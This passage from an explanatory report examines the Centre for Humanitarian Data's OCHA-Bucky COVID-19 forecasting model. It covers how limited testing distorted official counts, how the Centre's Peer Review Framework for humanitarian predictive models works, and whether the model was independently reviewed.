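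Recorded deaths also differed greatly. By 30 December 2020, Somalia had recorded 127 COVID-19 deaths and South Sudan 63, according to the *East & Horn of Africa COVID-19 Situation Report* (2020) from IOM, the UN's migration agency. South Sudan had averaged fewer than two deaths a week since April. Someone who predicted two deaths every week would have had a small average error without knowing anything about the epidemic. In most states, the best forecast for most weeks would have been zero.

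A forecast of many infections could look badly wrong against the official statistics either because the virus had spread slowly or because few people had taken a test. In *Impact of Policy and Funding Decisions on COVID-19 Surveillance Operations*, Shragai, Summers and colleagues (2021) studied how such decisions affected surveillance and case reports in South Sudan. They asked whether the low reported incidence across Africa was due to effective control, demographic factors or limitations in surveillance.

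Testing was scarce elsewhere too. In October 2020 OCHA counted 13 working laboratories in Afghanistan and described the country's laboratory capacity as limited. In Iraq, the health ministry reported 60,936 new cases in the week of 19 to 25 July 2021, 1,414 fewer than the week before. WHO's *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Situation Report, Week 29* (2021) attributed the fall to a drop in testing.

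Reported cases had fallen by about 2%. A model that treated this as the true trend would project a further fall of about 9% over four weeks. But if Iraq had carried out 10% fewer tests, and the number of cases found was proportional to testing, infections would have risen by about 9% in the week, or 39% over four weeks at that rate. If testing continued to decline, the official count might even match the mistaken forecast more closely than a correct one.

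Death counts avoid some of these problems, but many deaths also go unrecorded. IHME, a health research institute at the University of Washington, estimated that actual COVID-19 deaths in Iraq were 6.6 times the reported number in one week of December, apparently in 2022. This estimate comes from a model and covers a much later stage of the pandemic, so it does not show how many deaths went unrecorded in Iraq in 2020.

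OCHA-Bucky inferred the number of unreported cases from recorded deaths, so a gap of that size would have led it to project fewer than a sixth of the people who needed a hospital bed, even if it predicted the official case count exactly.

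## What part did the laboratory have in peer review, and was its model reviewed?

A visiting fellow and the Centre's staff designed its Peer Review Framework, apparently without APL. Under this kind of review, an outside epidemiologist might have questioned OCHA-Bucky's American fatality ratios or its national growth rates before the country offices started using the forecasts. In October 2020 the Centre announced that it was submitting OCHA-Bucky for review, and the model got through at least the first step. No reviewer's findings or final report have come to light, but a review may still have taken place.

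### Why the Centre wanted peer review

Partner organisations at the Centre for Humanitarian Data's forecasting workshop in April 2019 showed "particular interest" in a peer review mechanism, according to the Centre's *Workshop Report Predictive Analytics April 2019* (2019). They hoped it would strengthen ethical discussion and make modelling more transparent. The Centre asked Dani Poole, a Data Fellow in The Hague that June and July with a background in population health, to work out what form it should take.

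Poole (2019) interviewed more than 20 data scientists, ethicists, researchers and decision-makers and looked at how other fields check predictive models. Biomedical researchers had checklists for reporting machine-learning studies, and insurance companies faced reporting requirements for rates based on such models. Humanitarian agencies had no common equivalent. Poole learned from the interviews that technical reviews were fairly common, but that the sector also needed careful assessments of a model's ethics and of whether anyone could act on its results.

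In the resulting draft, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), the Centre listed three problems:

- **Technical quality.** Agencies had no shared standard for judging whether a model was sound.
- **Ethics.** Technical specialists often led the work, and they might not consider who would suffer if a model predicted a crisis that never came or missed one that did.
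- **Usefulness.** An agency might be unable to act on a forecast because it lacked the mandate, the policy or the resources.

The Centre later revised this list in *How can my organization ensure responsible data practice*, its guidance on models for the COVID-19 response. It added the lack of a standard for documenting models and their intended use, and merged usefulness into the technical standard under the name "operational readiness".

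### The five steps

The 2019 draft had three steps and called for three reviewers, one each for technical quality, ethics and humanitarian relevance. The Centre tested it on models from the Danish Refugee Council and from 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross. It found that the process focused too much on technical documentation and could miss issues that mattered to decision-makers. On 30 March 2020 the Centre for Humanitarian Data announced a simpler version with five steps:

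| Step | Document | Who completes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model submission | Model Card | The client, meaning the organisation that submits the model | Intended use, development, evaluation and readiness |
| Technical review | Model Evaluation Matrix | Technical reviewer | Strengths, weaknesses and suitable uses |
| Implementation plan | Implementation Plan, at first called the Implementation Card | The client | Actions that the model will trigger or inform |
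| Ethical review | Ethical Matrix | Ethical reviewer | Possible failures, the people they would affect and ways to reduce the harm |
| Final report | Model Report | The Centre, with the reviewers | Main findings and recommendations |

Judging by the 2019 checklist, a technical reviewer checks where the data came from, how the modellers handled gaps in it, what they assumed and how they measured performance. Where possible, the reviewer also reruns the code. The question about performance would have been awkward for OCHA-Bucky's makers, who had published no comparison of its forecasts with later events.

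The Ethical Matrix comes from the work of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote a book about harmful algorithms. It has a row for each group with a stake in the model, such as affected people, donors and the host government, and a column for each concern, such as false alarms, missed crises and bias. The reviewer colours each cell to show how serious the concern is for that group, and recommends ways to deal with the most serious concerns. In *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, Poirier counted 17 potential issues in the Framework's list.

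The reviewer of a drought trigger in Niger, for example, judged a false alarm more tolerable than a missed drought, because the planned aid would help people even if the rains came, while a missed drought would leave them without timely help. The reviewer recommended continuing to check the forecasts against observed rainfall, according to the *Model Report* (2023) of Niger's Anticipatory Action Working Group.

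The same reasoning would not always have worked for OCHA-Bucky. Extra masks are useful even if a predicted outbreak never comes, but closing a market on a false alarm costs traders income they may need for food. An ethical reviewer would have had to consider each use of the forecasts separately.

### Did APL help to design the Framework?

APL probably did not help write the Centre's peer review framework. In the 2019 draft, the Centre credited Poole with the initial version and named Leonardo Milano, Stuart Campo, Manu Singh and Kirsten Gelsdorf among those who had added detail. For the March 2020 version, it thanked 510, the Danish Refugee Council, the Rockefeller Foundation and O'Neil's firm, ORCAA. It did not name APL in either list.

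The dates also support this. The first draft came out about six months before the partnership with APL began. The second came out in the partnership's first month, after the Centre had tested the procedure with two other organisations.

The Rockefeller grant paid for both modelling and peer review, which may have caused some confusion, but the foundation and the Centre described the two separately. In *Anticipating Humanitarian Crises in the Age of Covid-19*, the foundation's announcement of the grant, Tachovsky and Linquiti described the review process as "pioneered by the Centre". The Centre's *Partnership with The Rockefeller Foundation to Create Early Insight into Crises* (2020) mentions APL in its section on models but not in the one on peer review.

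It is harder to tell whether APL contributed to the revision of May 2021. By then the Centre and APL had worked together for many months, and APL's staff could easily have commented on a draft or passed on lessons from OCHA-Bucky. No list of contributors to that version has come to light, nor has any other sign that they did. Later descriptions also leave APL out. Around 2022, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, held four workshops on improving the Framework. Its summary of the project, *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), attributes the Framework to the Centre and gives 510 and the Danish Refugee Council as example clients.

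The evidence fits a smaller role for APL, as the technical partner on a model that the Centre submitted for review. IBM had that role in the review of the Danish Refugee Council's model, Foresight.

### The Foresight review

Foresight predicts how many people in a country will be forced from their homes by conflict and other crises, one to three years ahead. It uses machine learning and open data from 18 sources. The Danish Refugee Council and IBM built it first for Afghanistan and Myanmar, and they completed its Model Card together.

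For the technical review, the Centre for Humanitarian Data put Foresight's developers in touch with the innovation team at UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, which knew the problem well because it had its own model, Jetson, for predicting displacement in Somalia. The reviewers found that the developers understood and had documented what Foresight could do. It could help explain the root causes of displacement and inform planning at national level, but the data were too limited for it to capture sudden movements of people.

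The review finished in August 2020, and the Centre published the Model Card and the evaluation in October. The process went no further because Foresight was still exploratory. Nobody had decided what an agency would do in response to a forecast, so an ethical reviewer could not assess the consequences of a wrong forecast. The Centre promised an ethical review and a final report once the model was ready for use.

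OCHA-Bucky would have been a difficult case under this rule. Six country offices were already receiving its forecasts, so it was hardly exploratory. But the Centre had not linked the forecasts to particular actions the way it had with its flood and drought triggers. To complete an Implementation Plan, it would have had to write down which decisions the forecasts were supposed to inform.

### How far did OCHA-Bucky get?

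On 20 October 2020, the Centre for Humanitarian Data wrote in its post on the Foresight review that it was "engaging with epidemiologists and ethical experts" to review OCHA-Bucky. Eight days later, when it released the code, the Centre wrote that it was submitting the model for independent technical and ethical review.

The first step followed within weeks, when the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *OCHA-Bucky Model Card* (2020) appeared on HDX on 25 November. The last trace of the review is an update to that file on 16 December. Searches found no names of reviewers and no Model Evaluation Matrix, Implementation Plan, Ethical Matrix or Model Report.

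The Centre's public document collection, as listed by AmeriGEOSS, has a Model Card and an evaluation for Foresight but only a Model Card for OCHA-Bucky. Reviewers may still have sent comments on OCHA-Bucky that the Centre never published. The 2019 rules let clients keep the findings private, and for at least two later reviews, the collection had only the final report, while the reviewers' matrices were on Google Drive.

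Still, the review most likely stalled. In October 2020 the Centre had no standing pool of reviewers and planned to create one "over the coming months", but it was still advertising for reviewers in May 2021. Doug Specht, one of the first outside academics known to have joined, did so around July 2021, according to CAMRI's *Doug Specht joins OCHA panel of Humanitarian Data experts*. Epidemiologists would also have been hard to recruit for unpaid work in the pandemic's first winter.

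There was also little time for a review. The 2019 draft allowed one to two months, but the reviews of the drought triggers in Burkina Faso and Niger each took at least seven. At that pace, a review of OCHA-Bucky starting in December 2020 would have ended in July 2021 or later, by which time the forecasts had probably stopped.

The timing of the review was also a problem. In March 2020, the Centre had argued that the pandemic showed the value of having validated models ready before or at the start of a crisis, but its own model was in use for months before it went to reviewers. The delay was defensible, because waiting for a full review could have left the offices without forecasts during the first wave. In its post about the Rockefeller grant, the Centre approvingly quoted Mike Ryan of the World Health Organization: "if you need to be right before you move, you will never win." A quick technical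 check in the summer, followed by the ethical review, might have been a reasonable compromise, since Foresight's technical review took only a month or two.

The Centre has since published final reports on eleven other models:

| Report listed | Models |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Cider, from the University of California, Berkeley |
| October 2022 | 510's model of typhoon damage in the Philippines |
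| February 2023 | Drought triggers for Burkina Faso and Niger |
| July 2023 | Flood triggers for Bangladesh and Nepal, a drought trigger for Chad, the INFORM Risk Index and a global displacement monitoring model |
| Date not established | Cooper/Smith's model of population movement in Malawi, and the Conflict Alert System (CAST) from ACLED, which collects data on conflicts |

The dates come from the Centre for Humanitarian Data's resource library. None of the eleven is an epidemic model, and Foresight is not among them.

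### Could the Centre review its own model?

The Centre describes several of these reports as "independent reviews". That makes sense for a model like Cider, which the Centre had not built. But the Centre co-developed OCHA-Bucky, so any independence had to come from the outside reviewers.

The reviewers would have worked within a process that the Centre controlled. Under the 2019 draft, the head of the predictive analytics team appoints a moderator from that team. The moderator chooses the reviewers, passes on the client's documents and writes up the results, and the client decides whether to publish them. For OCHA-Bucky, the Centre would have been both moderator and client. Milano, who led the team, had helped write the Framework and co-authored the model. Singh had also worked on both.

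The 2019 draft of the Framework barred reviewers from assessing their own organisation's models and asked them to sign their reviews. In its later call for reviewers, the Centre for Humanitarian Data extended the ban to "any other potential conflict of interest". These rules would have excluded staff of both OCHA and APL from reviewing OCHA-Bucky.

The best evidence that such a review can be critical comes from Burkina Faso, where the Centre's own team had built the model behind a drought trigger. An expert from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre did the technical review, and OCHA identified the ethical reviewer as an expert from DFID, Britain's former aid department. OCHA published their often blunt findings in its *Model Report* (2022). The technical reviewer considered the trigger ready for a pilot but wanted better checks of its forecasts and more thought about the harm a false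 alarm could do in a country at war. The ethical reviewer asked why the plan left out the high-risk Est region, whether the $15 million would do more good elsewhere, and why nobody had done a full analysis of risks and benefits.

Outside reviewers still depend on what the client shows them. Partnership on AI found a risk that clients would leave unflattering information out of the Model Card, and that the volunteer reviewers struggled to find time and were sometimes unsure whether they were supposed to run the code. Similarly, the British Government Actuary's Department, which separately checked an OCHA drought trigger in Malawi, stated in its *Malawi Dry Spell Anticipatory Action Trigger QA review* that it had relied on OCHA's documents without verifying them and that its comments were not a "sign off".

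OCHA-Bucky was easier to check because anyone could download its code and methodology. But a reviewer would still have needed the old forecasts and the settings for each country to find out how well it had worked. The Centre could also have ignored a reviewer's advice, since the Framework, unlike a scientific journal, does not require clients to make the recommended changes.
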